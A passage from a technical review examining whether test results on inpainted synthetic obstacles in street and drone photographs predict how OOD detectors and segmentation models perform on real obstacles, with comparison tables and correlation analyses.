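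If an inserted penguin is left unlabelled, a detector that correctly flags it is scored as raising a false alarm. The COinCO comparison suggests that this could happen often. Of the 741 edits that Grounding DINO rejected, 395 did contain the requested object. A tester who deleted the label but kept the picture after each rejection would leave an unlabelled outlier in more than half of those pictures.

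POC avoids this by rejecting the whole image, which uses up one attempt. If the photograph contains other painted objects worth keeping, the program can restore the original pixels wherever the check found no object. If the edit replaced a car, the program should also restore the car's label, or the picture will contain an unlabelled ID object instead.

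## Whether results on inpainted objects predict results on real ones

If a detector finds 84% of the penguins and sofas painted into street photographs, a tester may hope that it will also find about 84% of real obstacles. A more modest hope is that a detector that beats another on painted objects will also beat it on real ones, whatever the exact scores. The tester may also hope that if a detector misses certain painted objects, it will miss similar real ones.

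Results on inpainted objects can predict detectors' scores on real objects, their ranking, or which objects they miss, without predicting all three. If every detector scores 20 points higher on inpainted objects than on real ones, the inpainted results overstate the scores but still rank the detectors correctly. Two detectors can also have equal scores and miss quite different objects.

There is little evidence on whether results on inpainted objects predict results on real ones. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, notes that using synthetic test images to reveal failures has received little attention in object detection. No study seems to have compared purpose-built OOD detectors on real and inpainted objects in the same photographs.

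### When matching scores are a coincidence

Mütze and colleagues came closest to testing this, though with ordinary and open-vocabulary detectors. They compared 179 Lost and Found photographs, each with one real object, with 3,539 inpainted versions in which a hybrid of things named by random nouns replaces the real object. The camera, street and position are therefore the same in both sets. The table gives results for the prompt "object", except for Faster R-CNN, an older detector that takes no text. An object counts as missed if no box with a confidence of at least 0.1 overlapped its label by more than half.

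| Detector | AuPRC, real | AuPRC, inpainted | Missed, real | Missed, inpainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 65.2% | 65.9% | 14% | 16% |
| OmDet-Turbo | 36.6% | 38.7% | 15% | 25% |
| MDETR | 21.5% | 19.4% | 21% | 38% |
| YOLO-World | 11.7% | 10.1% | 88% | 89% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.4% | 4.0% | 79% | 38% |

Grounding DINO's results on real and inpainted objects are almost identical. But with only 179 real objects, its true miss rate on them could be anywhere from about 10% to 20%. Faster R-CNN missed twice as many real objects as inpainted ones, while MDETR missed roughly twice as many inpainted objects as real ones. The similarity in Grounding DINO's results also depends on the prompt, since with "object on the street" it missed 9% of the real objects and 26% of the inpainted ones.

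The detector's AP over the ten overlap thresholds fell from 55% to 20%, which could be due to a lack of photorealism or to loose boxes. The evidence mostly favours loose boxes. In the example pictures from Mütze and colleagues, each hybrid is labelled with the original object's box, which it may not fill.

Grounding DINO's average recall over the ten thresholds is consistent with this. It fell from 73.5% on real objects to 33.2% on hybrids, although the detector still found 84% of the hybrids at the 50% threshold. Dividing average recall by recall at the 50% threshold suggests that a hybrid it found passed about four of the ten thresholds on average, compared with eight or nine for a real object. This estimate is approximate because the two recall figures use different confidence limits.

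The hybrids and the real objects differed most clearly when Mütze and colleagues lowered the required overlap from 50% to 10%. AuPRC rose from 65.9% to 80.6% on the hybrids, but only from 65.2% to 67.9% on the real objects. Grounding DINO evidently drew boxes that overlapped the labels of many hybrids by between 10% and 50%. False boxes are unlikely to explain the difference, since it drew about ten per image in both sets.

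Realism may still matter, because a detector might draw a box around only the most recognisable part of a strange hybrid. Redrawing the labels of a hundred hybrids by hand would do much to settle whether realism matters.

At the looser threshold, Grounding DINO does clearly better on the hybrids than on the real objects. The near-perfect match at 50% therefore seems to occur because the hybrids are easier to find but their labels fit worse, and these two differences cancel out.

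Scores on inpainted and real objects also differ in anomaly segmentation, which does not use boxes. De Jorge and colleagues tested Mask2Anomaly, which groups pixels into masks and scores whole masks, after fine-tuning it on pasted COCO objects. Its AuPRC was 93.9% on Cityscapes-POC, their inpainted test set based on Cityscapes, but 64.5% on the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found, the real set whose scenes are closest to Cityscapes.

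Part of this gap may come from a different share of outlier pixels. The same detector scored 78.9% on RoadAnomaly and about 95% on both parts of SegmentMeIfYouCan. Because scores differ this much between real sets, an inpainted set has no single "real" score to match.

### Forty models on real and inpainted outliers

The largest study of whether models keep their order comes from Loiseau and colleagues, who tested 40 public segmentation models on real and inpainted outliers. All 40 were trained only on Cityscapes, and they range from the small MobileNetV3 to the much stronger SegFormer-B5. None is an OOD detector, so the team derived two anomaly scores from each model's ordinary output. One was the largest logit. The other was the entropy of the class probabilities $p_i$,

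$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

which is high when a model spreads its probability over many classes.

Each model was tested on RoadAnomaly21 (the 100 web images of SegmentMeIfYouCan) and on Cityscapes photographs with inpainted objects. The metrics were FPR95, AUROC and two versions of AuPRC, one with outlier pixels as the positive class and one with ordinary pixels. The real and inpainted results were then compared using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the 40 points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

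On 656 images that people had selected for quality, the correlations between results on inpainted and real objects were around 0.8 for most metrics and for both anomaly scores. They were weaker on all 23,040 images from the automatic pipeline. The curators had removed pictures with badly mismatched colours and partial objects, such as an animal's head without a body. Label contamination may also have weakened the correlations, because the list of 42 objects includes "baby", which belongs to the Cityscapes class "person".

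A correlation of 0.8 is less reassuring for someone who has to choose between two detectors. If both sets of results follow a normal distribution, the chance that two randomly chosen models have the same order on both sets is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

which is 80% for $r = 0.8$. Guessing would give 50%.

The chance is lower for models of similar quality. If a tester considers only models whose inpainted scores have half the original spread, a correlation of 0.8 falls to about 0.56 and the chance falls to about 69%. The 40 models include eight versions of SegFormer and several networks that differ mainly in size, so they provide fewer than 40 independent comparisons.

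A model that is good at segmentation may do better on every test, whether the objects are inpainted or real. In a separate experiment on weather, Loiseau and colleagues checked for this by testing how well accuracy on ordinary Cityscapes photographs predicted real results. For night scenes, results on synthetic images correlated with real results more than twice as strongly as Cityscapes accuracy did. The experiment with inpainted objects has no such comparison, so general segmentation ability might explain some of the 0.8 correlation.

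The correlation between the models' entropy on real outliers and on inpainted ones was higher, at 0.94, with or without curation. A control experiment used inpainted cars. The models responded to these much as they did to real cars, and quite differently than to inpainted outliers, so they were probably not reacting only to traces of the generator. But these results cover only entropy inside the outlier, and a detector must also give low scores to the rest of the street.

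The 656 curated images later became part of a public competition, which Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024) describe in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*. The competition averages each model's OOD results over these images and the real ones from SegmentMeIfYouCan. An average AuPRC of 84% could mean 84% on both sets, or 98% on inpainted objects and 70% on real ones. Vu and colleagues found that the correlation between the competition's subsets varied, so readers need separate figures for inpainted and real objects.

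### Choosing between good detectors

The ranking of methods built to find outliers can change completely between inpainted and real objects. Liu and colleagues, who developed ClimaOoD, tested four such methods on real photographs and on their own generated scenes with inpainted objects. The methods were RbA, which flags pixels that every known class rejects; RPL, which adds a small module to a fixed segmentation network; UNO, which has an extra class for outliers; and Mask2Anomaly. The table shows each method's AP before any training on ClimaOoD.

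| Detector | Lost and Found, Fishyscapes version | RoadAnomaly | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | ClimaOoD, clear city streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 78.3% | 88.6% | 89.4% | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| UNO | 74.5% | 87.2% | 90.3% | 80.1% | 74.8% |
| RPL | 70.6% | 71.6% | 88.5% | 96.7% | 74.0% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 69.5% | 80.1% | 95.5% | 92.8% | 60.0% |

RbA is best on three of the four real sets and worst on ClimaOoD. Bad weather can't explain this, because the last column contains only clear city streets and the ranking is the same in all twelve combinations of place and weather that Liu and colleagues report.

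The generated scenery is a more likely cause. On the clear city streets, RbA had an FPR95 of 23%, compared with 4% on the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found, so it may be raising false alarms on generated road and buildings. If so, inpainting into real photographs would avoid much of the problem.

Liu and colleagues also report correlations of 0.86 for entropy and 0.87 for the largest logit between their images and RoadAnomaly21. So a high correlation between raw uncertainty scores does not guarantee that detectors will rank in the same order on both sets of images. The quality of the generator also affected these correlations. For entropy, the correlation was 0.72 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.86 with version 2 and 0.88 with the larger Stable Diffusion XL.

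POC keeps the real background, which makes its results a fairer test. The AuPRC of two methods that de Jorge and colleagues fine-tuned on different objects shows how well the inpainted test set agrees with two real ones:

| Method and training objects | Cityscapes-POC (inpainted) | Lost and Found, Fishyscapes version (real) | RoadAnomaly (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly, pasted COCO | 93.9% | 64.5% | 78.9% |
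| Mask2Anomaly, inpainted COCO | 94.7% | 73.0% | 78.0% |
| Mask2Anomaly, inpainted street objects | 95.8% | 68.8% | 82.3% |
| RPL, pasted COCO | 88.4% | 58.4% | 59.2% |
| RPL, inpainted COCO | 94.3% | 69.2% | 64.2% |
| RPL, inpainted street objects | 93.2% | 74.2% | 69.4% |

Large differences on inpainted objects also appear on real ones. Without fine-tuning, Mask2Anomaly scored only 35.4% on Cityscapes-POC and RPL 13.8%, and both also did worse than every fine-tuned version in the table on the two real sets. Fine-tuning with pasted objects raised Mask2Anomaly's score on Cityscapes-POC to 93.9%. De Jorge and colleagues take this gain as a sign that their test sets measure real ability, since the pasted objects did not come from the generator that made the test objects.

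Small differences on inpainted objects do not reliably carry over to real ones. The six versions in the table form 15 pairs. Nine of these pairs have the same order on Cityscapes-POC as on Lost and Found, and 12 have the same order on Cityscapes-POC as on RoadAnomaly. Only eight have the same order on both real sets. In this small sample, then, the inpainted set predicts each real set at least as well as one real set predicts the other.

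Many of the margins are under two points and could be noise. Four of the six versions were also trained on the kind of inpainted objects that POC produces, which may help them on Cityscapes-POC.

The detectors that Mütze and colleagues compared also rank the same on real and inpainted objects only with some prompts. With the prompt "object", all five detectors have the same order by AuPRC on both sets. With "object on the street", YOLO-World is first on real objects with 58.7% but third among the four open-vocabulary detectors on inpainted ones with 28.5%. Three of the six pairs among those four change order. Across all five prompts, the best combination of detector and prompt is still Grounding DINO with "object" on both sets.

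*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, October 2026) directly tests whether results on synthetic images predict results on real ones, though for ordinary object detection in drone photographs. It compared four systems that find road debris from a text description, including Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The real test set had 76 photographs. The synthetic set had 200 images, made by giving an image editor drone photographs and written instructions, without a mask. People then reviewed every image and drew the bounding boxes by hand.

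All four systems scored lower on the synthetic images but ranked in the same order. Four systems can be ranked in 24 ways, so the probability of a match by chance is about 4%. Zhi and colleagues also recalculated the scores on 10,000 random resamples of the images. They counted a pair of systems as reversed only if the resamples clearly favoured one on real images and the other on synthetic ones, and found none. With 76 real photographs, however, this check can easily miss small differences.

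Their other experiment had the opposite outcome. Four detectors of traffic objects all scored higher on 446 synthetic images than on 1,610 real ones. A different detector ranked first on each set, and three of the six pairs of detectors switched order, which is as many as a random ordering would reverse on average.

These synthetic images showed fires, illegal fishing, street vendors and other special scenes, while the real ones came from a general drone dataset. The wider synthetic collection also had too few small objects. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered, but the ranking held in the one with matching scenes, a similar number of objects per image and hand-drawn boxes.

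### Whether the same scenes cause failures

Mütze and colleagues counted the misses in each of the 179 Lost and Found scenes to find out whether failures recur in the same scenes. They made four inpainted sets, each with about 20 different hybrids per scene, and varied the sampler, the denoising strength and the initial fill of the masked region between sets. The miss counts correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 between any two inpainted sets, but only at 0.44 to 0.61 between the inpainted sets and the real objects.

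Much of this gap could be due to chance rather than a failure to predict real misses. Each real scene has only one object, so its result is a single hit or miss, while an inpainted set's result for a scene is an average of about 20 hits or misses. Suppose the chance of a miss is 5% in four fifths of the scenes and 60% in the rest, and is the same for real and inpainted objects. Two inpainted sets would then correlate at about 0.92, but either would correlate with the real results at only about 0.58. The observed figures are therefore compatible with close agreement between real and inpainted objects, though they don't prove it.

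Denoising strength may also have affected the result. A strength below 1 preserves some of the real object, which could raise the correlation with real misses. Two sets with a strength of 0.7 had correlations of 0.51 and 0.45 with the real results, and the set with a strength of 1 had a correlation of 0.44. The differences are small but in the expected direction.

In these sets, every object in a given scene stood in the same place. When Mütze and colleagues placed objects at random road positions instead, they found blind spots elsewhere on the road in scenes where Grounding DINO had detected nearly everything. Scenes where it had missed most objects also had places where it missed none. The blind spots moved when the team changed the detector or the prompt, and they conclude that location matters more than the type of object.

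Small experiments support the idea that the type of object matters little to Grounding DINO. With the prompt "object on the street", it boxed 162 of 179 real objects, and also 162 of the 179 plain grey ovals that the team placed over them. It boxed only one of 16 patches of copied road, and none of 21 failed edits that contained only background. The detector therefore boxed almost anything that stood out from the road, but a visible seam alone rarely led to a detection. Finding objects in this way doesn't require distinguishing unfamiliar ones from familiar ones.

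The blind spots are so far a prediction. Mütze and colleagues propose testing it directly by placing real objects where Grounding DINO missed the inpainted ones. This would also show whether some of the blind spots came from the inpainted objects' implausible sizes.

Failures on the scenery are easier to trust, because POC leaves the scenery almost untouched. After fine-tuning on pasted COCO objects, Mask2Anomaly had an AuPRC of 93.9% on POC's Cityscapes set, 85.5% on its Indian set and 72.8% on its set of night and bad-weather photographs. RPL had 88.4%, 78.7% and 65.4%. In one night photograph, the dark sky had a particularly high anomaly score. The sky's pixels are real, so this false alarm would occur without any inpainting.

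De Jorge and colleagues attribute the whole decline to the change of scene, because the list of outliers stays the same. But the generator paints new objects for every photograph, and it may paint a sheep less well in a night scene. There are also exceptions. After training on inpainted street objects, RPL scored about 86% on both the Indian and bad-weather sets, and Mask2Anomaly without fine-tuning did better on the Indian scenes than on Cityscapes.

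### Why success in training is weaker evidence

If a detector trains on inpainted outliers and then finds real ones, the painted objects must have something in common with real objects. Ilyas and colleagues provide strong evidence of this on OoDIS, a benchmark of real street photographs that scores boxes around unusual objects. Their version of Grounding DINO, fine-tuned on inpainted outliers, exceeded the best earlier method on all three parts:

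| Method | RoadObstacle AP | RoadAnomaly AP | Fishyscapes AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method, open-vocabulary detection without OOD training | 48.5% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Grounding DINO fine-tuned on inpainted outliers | 55.6% | 29.4% | 39.2% |

A detector that takes no text gained even more from the inpainted objects. Without them, its AP was 12.0% on RoadObstacle and 2.4% on RoadAnomaly. With a quarter of them, its AP rose to 46.4% and 26.1%, and the full set added little. The vocabulary test described earlier suggests that this detector had learned more than how to recognize particular objects.

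Objects that would make a poor test can still work for training. Loiseau and colleagues trained RbA on their curated images and on the uncurated ones, then tested it on real photographs. AuPRC was 84.9% with the curated images, 84.8% with the uncurated ones, and 85.3% with plain pasted objects. Curation had improved the agreement between real and inpainted test results, but it made almost no difference to training. A good training result therefore doesn't establish that testing on the same images would rank detectors correctly.

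A tester who used Cityscapes-POC to choose among RPL's three training sets would pick inpainted COCO objects, which gave the highest AuPRC there, 94.3%. But that set is not the best on any of the four real test sets in the comparison (both parts of SegmentMeIfYouCan, RoadAnomaly and the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found). On the web images of SegmentMeIfYouCan, it is the worst by a wide margin. There, compared with training on pasted objects, it lowers AuPRC by the ten points mentioned earlier and raises FPR95 under convention (b) from 18.1% to 46.8%.
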